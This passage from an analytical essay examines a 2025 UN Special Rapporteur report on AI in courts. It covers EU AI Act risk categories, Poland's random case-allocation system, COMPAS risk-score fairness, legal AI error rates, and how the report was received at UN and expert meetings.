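The frameworks also differ on litigants choosing a court with software that predicts how a particular judge will rule. Point 8(a) does not apply, because the user is not a court. Under the Charter, such use would wait for more research. Satterthwaite thinks these tools arguably let some litigants manipulate the system, and notes that France banned this kind of analysis in 2019.

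### A tool that summarises evidence

Suppose a builder and a customer are in court over a delayed building extension, and the file contains 400 emails. An AI tool lists the main events in date order for the judge, then adds a paragraph on who seems to have caused the delay.

The European Commission would treat the chronology alone as outside point 8(a), because it organises the evidence without evaluating it. The paragraph on the delay would make the tool high-risk, because that paragraph evaluates the case itself and so would not qualify as a preparatory task. If the tool also rated the customer's reliability as a witness, that would be profiling, and no exception could apply.

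The Charter's appendix does not grade this tool. The closest entry covers case-law search, but a summary of contested evidence can influence a ruling much more directly. The Charter's general principles would still require the judge to understand the tool and remain in control.

Satterthwaite would leave the choice to judges, after a pilot and a check on whether they could realistically verify the output. Judges would also have to consider low-tech alternatives, such as asking both sides for an agreed chronology.

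Her concern about omissions exposes a weakness in the Commission's distinction. If a chronology covers only 30 of the 400 emails, one of the other 370 might show the customer agreeing to a later date. The chronology could then mislead the judge even though the tool evaluated nothing. Her approach deals with this risk better, but it gives an inspector no clear rule to enforce.

### Allocating cases to judges

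Under the draft guidelines, software that assigns cases by specialisation, workload or holiday schedule is administrative, so it is not high-risk. But the choice of judge can affect the result. Satterthwaite warns that an algorithm could send cases against the government to pro-government judges, and that parties may have no real way to appeal.

Satterthwaite's example is SLPS, Poland's system for randomly assigning cases to judges. The justice minister developed it and wrote its rules, and its source code is secret. In a single draw, it gave one judge 56 cases and other judges few or none.

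In February 2025 a Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice whether a judge chosen this way forms an independent tribunal "previously established by law". The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025) shows that the court relied partly on recital 61 of the AI Act. The recital was weak support because, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* notes, the Act did not apply to these events, and a random number generator is not obviously AI.

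The dispute began with a human decision. The court's college, an administrative body, had released another judge from the cases before SLPS drew a replacement. The Warsaw court thought this broke national rules. EU Law Radar argues that a random draw after an improper removal makes the outcome look like chance. In an earlier Polish case, a college took about 70 cases from a judge without her consent or any explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union required objective criteria and stated reasons for such decisions, according to its press release *Independence of judges*.

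Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court in Rowicz, also focused on the removal. In March 2026 he proposed that EU law should rule out withdrawals without set criteria and reasons, even when the judge consents. He accepted random allocation if safeguards prevented arbitrary use and undue interference.

On 15 October 2026, the Court accepted the new panel as an independent and impartial tribunal, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). The first judge had asked to be released, and the Court did not require that the judge concerned be able to challenge the reassignment. It also indicated that SLPS should work under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. Litigants could learn from such rules how a draw should work, but to check a particular draw they would need the code or a reliable record of that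 draw.

Poland had already begun changing the system. Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek said judges called it "ziobrolotek", a pun on a lottery and the name of former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, because one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reports his plan to draw only the reporting judge at random on three-judge panels. The head of the court division would choose the other two under a set procedure. Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, has found that rules letting division heads choose panel members conflict with the statute requiring a draw. The plan reduces dependence on secret software but brings back some of the human discretion that random allocation was meant to remove.

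### Risk scores and AI evidence in criminal cases

Satterthwaite is much firmer about criminal justice. She says states should never use predictive analytics "as a basis for prosecution or detention". She also says prosecutors should build a case on AI evidence only if they are confident that it is rigorously tested and not discriminatory, and that the defence can challenge it after disclosure, and that judges should hold AI evidence to the same standard as traditional forensic methods, with no exemption for privately owned tools.

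US courts have admitted evidence from ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, in 200 criminal cases, sometimes without a hearing on whether it was admissible, while its developers kept the source code secret. Police may also find a suspect with facial recognition and then rely at trial on a witness who picked out the same person's photo. The defence then cannot challenge the facial recognition because it never appears in the record. This problem would remain even if judges applied Satterthwaite's admissibility standard perfectly, so disclosure by the police matters as much as the standard.

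The AI Act allows more than Satterthwaite would. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists individual crime prediction as a banned practice, but the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. *Annex III* classifies police tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" through profiling as high-risk, so they can be lawful. A tool could therefore meet the Act's requirements and still produce a score that Satterthwaite would keep out of a detention decision.

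Satterthwaite's main evidence of bias comes from COMPAS, a risk score used in some US courts. She cites a 2016 analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, by Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. Among those not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. She describes the tool as an aid to sentencing, but Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

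Satterthwaite does not mention the dispute that followed. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Statisticians then showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both measures of fairness when two groups have different rearrest rates.

In a simplified example, police later rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

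| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| All people not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Share of those people wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have been flagged as those in group B. These false alarms seem more important for detention decisions, because each one could jail someone needlessly. Rearrest is also a poor measure of crime if police arrest one group more readily.

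The COMPAS analysis is ten years old and does not show how biased current tools are. It supports Satterthwaite's caution better than her absolute rule, because a more accurate or differently designed score might do less harm than judges' unaided guesses. A ban that applies regardless of accuracy needs a different argument, such as that nobody should lose their liberty because of how similar people behaved.

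### Error rates and missing measurements

The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools are also out of date, because they come from 2024 tests of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates include real cases the tools misdescribed as well as invented ones.

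More favourable results came in October 2025, when Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reported that three legal research products and ChatGPT each outscored a group of lawyers on US legal research questions. Its comparison left out the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products and scored overall quality as well as accuracy, so it does not show how far those products' hallucination rates have fallen. But it weakens any argument that courts should avoid AI research tools because people make fewer mistakes.

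Courts publish little evidence of this kind. In June 2026 CEPEJ's public database listed 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. CEPEJ placed 33 of the new tools under decision support, 25 under information services and 14 under sorting, allocation and workflow, with many tools in two categories. One Bulgarian system predicts outcomes and generates draft rulings from case law that judges have selected. Fewer than 176 of the tools are specialised judicial AI, because the database includes ordinary digital tools and general chatbots such as Gemini and Copilot. The total also does not measure how often judges use the tools.

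CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way to collect and analyse data on the effects of these tools. AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but CEPEJ found no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. Courts therefore lack some of the information they need to weigh benefits against risks, as Satterthwaite recommends. A court can easily count the cases it closes each month, but it also has to count wrong decisions to know whether the extra speed is worth the risk.

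## How the report was received and cited

### The presentation in New York

Satterthwaite presented the UN report on 22 October 2025 to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights. Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025) reproduces that day's UN press release. In it she warns states against "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating technology as the answer to every problem, because it can lead them to adopt systems that threaten human rights and harm the climate. She also asks them to consider traditional tools alongside AI, since many people still lack access to digital services.

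One sentence in the press release makes a stronger claim than the UN report. In the report, Satterthwaite writes that human rights depend on people, particularly judges, having "realistic and clearly defined responsibilities in relation to AI tools". According to the press release, they depend on people, particularly judges, who "make decisions about the design and deployment of AI tools in justice systems". A judge can be responsible for checking a transcription tool without having any say in its design, and a court that buys a finished product may be unable to give judges that say. Later in the press release, she returns to the narrower claim that the judicial branch should control innovations that might affect judges' decisions.

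The press release also gives the climate more prominence than her evidence justifies. The UN report contains no figure for the energy use or emissions of any court tool, and no method for weighing them against a benefit such as shorter delays. The press release leaves out her firmest rule, which is against using predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention, and her doubts about whether judges can really check AI output.

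It also leaves out the states' replies. She cites earlier submissions from Latvia, Morocco, Venezuela and the Attorney General's Office of Uruguay as evidence that states want AI to solve problems, including in their courts.

### What the submissions contributed

In her footnotes, Satterthwaite credits written submissions from 19 contributors. Sixteen are states or state bodies, such as Brazil's Supreme Court. The others are the Paris Bar, the Mongolian Judges' Association and one individual, Ammar Younas.

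Human rights organisations also sent her submissions. Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* (2025) answers her questions about how judges use AI and the problems this causes. Derechos Digitales' *Response to call for inputs for the thematic report* (2025) presents cases from courts in several Latin American countries, including Argentina and Brazil. Satterthwaite does not credit either organisation, or the European Criminal Bar Association, in her footnotes. She may still have used their arguments, and some non-profits that build legal tools appear in the UN report because she interviewed or consulted them. But most of the written evidence she credits comes from the authorities that run or fund the courts, which have an interest in describing their own systems favourably.

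Several contributions can be followed from a footnote to a recommendation, or to the point where she stopped short of one.

| Contributor | Point or proposal | What Satterthwaite did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Bar | Free or subsidised AI tools for lawyers who work alone or in pairs | Recommended similar schemes to bar associations, states and technology companies |
| Azerbaijan | "Sandboxes", controlled settings for trying out AI tools and rules | Recommended them to states |
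| Mozambique | Rich countries' courts may become digital while poorer ones stay on paper | Repeated the warning and recommended a global AI fund, partly reserved for legal uses |
| Colombia's Ministry of Justice | AI analysis of court data to plan services | Called it promising, but did not recommend it |

The Paris Bar had the most direct effect. Satterthwaite describes its scheme as a remedy for the advantage large firms gain from expensive research tools, then extends the idea to public interest lawyers.

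Her caution about the Colombian proposal is well founded. If few people from a remote district bring cases, the reason may be that they cannot reach a court rather than that they have no disputes. A ministry that planned from those figures could close the nearest courthouse and make access even harder.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI until adequate safeguards exist. Satterthwaite cites this advice but does not call for a moratorium in courts. A moratorium would have been hard to reconcile with her view that a court with a severe backlog may reasonably accept some risk.

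### The International Association of Judges

The International Association of Judges, which had helped to organise Satterthwaite's consultations, publicised the report in a three-sentence news item, *AI in judicial systems*. The item mentions the human judge, the human lawyer, training and transparency, without endorsing or disputing any of them.

The association also loosely paraphrases her main institutional claim as a call for "judicial oversight of any technological innovation". Satterthwaite wants judges to decide, not just oversee, but usually only on tools that might affect their work. A ministry could satisfy the association's version by letting a committee of judges comment on software it had already bought.

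### The "myth of verification" at an expert meeting

One of her more specific ideas, the "myth of verification", came up again on 5 February 2026 at a meeting of more than 200 people from governments, the legal field, international organisations, companies and civil society. Pathfinders, a network hosted by New York University that works on access to justice, organised the meeting with the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice and the UN missions of Costa Rica and Denmark. Pathfinders' *21 Lessons from an Expert Discussion on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the UN Special Rapporteur with the phrase and endorses the idea.

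However, Pathfinders changes the phrase's meaning by applying it to uncritical trust in an algorithm's output, which is closer to automation bias. For Satterthwaite, the myth is the belief that review by a judge is a reliable remedy for AI's risks. A judge who distrusts every AI output has no automation bias, but she still cannot see whether skewed data affected a risk score. Training might reduce automation bias without making the tool any easier to inspect.

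Pathfinders then adds that AI is best suited to binary tasks that are easy to verify, and least suited to predicting or recommending outcomes. Satterthwaite does not divide tasks this way. The Stanford and Chicago study of default judgments gives the rule some support, since its reviewers worked from a fixed list of requirements. The word "binary" is less helpful, because a yes-or-no question such as whether an appeal is admissible can require difficult legal judgement, and a wrong "no" can end the case.

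Two more of the lessons closely match the UN report without citing it. One is that summaries, chronologies and rewritten judgments can change a decision even when they look administrative. The other is that judiciaries should decide for themselves when and how to use AI.

The meeting is weak evidence that outsiders had accepted Satterthwaite's arguments, because her external legal adviser, Katarina Sydow, sat on the panel about AI in courts. Satterthwaite thanks Sydow in the UN report for research and analysis. The summary does not attribute its lessons to individual speakers, so these points may have come from Sydow.

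### Objections raised at the same meeting

Some of the other lessons are in tension with Satterthwaite's position, although Pathfinders does not direct them at her. The most substantial one concerns lawyers. She pairs the right to a human judge with a right to a human lawyer, which she derives from the right to counsel of one's choosing. Pathfinders points out that for many people with a legal problem, the alternative to an AI tool is no help rather than a lawyer. A right to a human lawyer would do little for a tenant facing eviction, for example, unless someone paid for the lawyer.

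Satterthwaite accepts that many legal problems fall outside the right to counsel, and she encourages AI tools that explain the law or help people complain. But she opposes governments replacing legal aid lawyers with cheaper software.

Satterthwaite does not say what error rate would be acceptable in a tool used by people without a lawyer. She wants lawyers to review such tools continually, because users who receive wrong advice may have no straightforward remedy. That review is expensive, and developers told her that they had not found a lasting source of funding. A strict standard could therefore force a tool to close even if it was imperfect but better than nothing. She recognises that new regulation can have this effect, and recommends sandboxes partly so that states can experiment with the rules.

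Pathfinders also reports that most AI projects in justice remain scattered pilots, aimed at efficiency and unconnected to wider reform. Satterthwaite recommends more pilots, but she asks states to share the results and to focus on common problems that often go unresolved. She also wants the tools to work with the courts' own systems. This would make the pilots more useful, but a court would still need to decide in advance what result would justify expanding or ending a project.

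Pathfinders and Satterthwaite are also closer than they seem on how quickly courts should act. Pathfinders calls doing nothing "a governance failure", because people who work in the justice system already use AI whether or not rules exist. Satterthwaite urges courts to move cautiously, but she also says training and guidance must be available whatever a state decides about official tools.

### Agreement that does not show influence

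In May 2026 the UN human rights office held another event with Pathfinders, the Netherlands and Costa Rica. The web page for Pathfinders' *Meeting Summary* (2026) lists the "irreplaceability of the human judge" among the themes but does not mention Satterthwaite. European bar associations were already asking for a right to a human judge in 2021, so later support for one is not evidence that people took the idea from the UN report.

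*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), a piece of legal scholarship that overlaps with Satterthwaite's work, compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States. It organises the subject by what courts do, from core judicial work to court management and contact with the public, whereas Satterthwaite organises it by the rights at stake. The Pakistani assistant of the same name is a separate project.

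The UN report had already cited work by two of the three. Colleen Chien co-wrote the field study of legal aid professionals, and Isabela Ferrari co-wrote the March 2020 article on Brazil's VICTOR system. Satterthwaite's figures for Brazil's backlog and VICTOR's speed came from that article, so they were more than five years old when she used them to illustrate a present-day choice.

Counting citations also requires searching under more than one title. The United Nations library record for A/80/169, *Independence of judges and lawyers* (2025), uses that general heading as the main title and lists the title about AI only in the contents.

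By autumn 2026, discussion at the UN had extended to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The UN human rights office and Pathfinders held an event on them in New York on 24 September. Pathfinders' *Rights, Remedies and AI Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a shift from AI that assists human decision-makers to AI that acts. Experts at the event discussed how existing law applies to harm involving AI and who should be liable, according to Pathfinders' *Meeting Summary* (2026), published in November.

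Most of the court tools in the UN report produce something for a person to use, such as a translation, a prediction or a draft. An AI agent might search a case file, request missing documents and set a hearing date before any judge looked at the case. Satterthwaite's warning that assistance can turn into interference would apply more strongly, because the judge would have to review the agent's earlier choices as well as the final document.

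### Her work since the report

Satterthwaite spoke about AI again on 20 June 2026, at a London seminar held by the Bar Human Rights Committee of England and Wales with UNESCO's network of experts on AI and the rule of law. She joined a panel on judicial independence with John Sorabji of University College London. According to the committee's *BHRC hosts seminar on AI, Human Rights & Rule of Law* (2026), the panel discussed gaps in judges' training and the need to guard against techno-solutionism. Thomson Reuters, whose legal research tools she had criticised for their error rates, was one of the seminar's supporters.

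Her next report to the Human Rights Council, presented on 25 June 2026, turned from AI to principles for appointing judges. She also presented a report on her visit to Guatemala and a paper on the misuse of justice systems for political or economic ends. Mink (2026), in *The Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges Proposes Principles*, reports that several states shared Satterthwaite's concern about falling public trust in the judiciary.

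Speakers had a minute and a half each, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2026), which left little room for a detailed reply. The European Union's *HRC62* (2026) is typical of these short statements. The EU agreed that selection should rest on merit and criteria set in advance, then asked how states could protect lawyers who take politically sensitive cases, but did not mention AI.

The rules for appointing judges affect Satterthwaite's proposals on AI. She recommends that judges choose which tools their courts buy, but a government that can fill a court's senior posts with loyal judges can still influence that choice.
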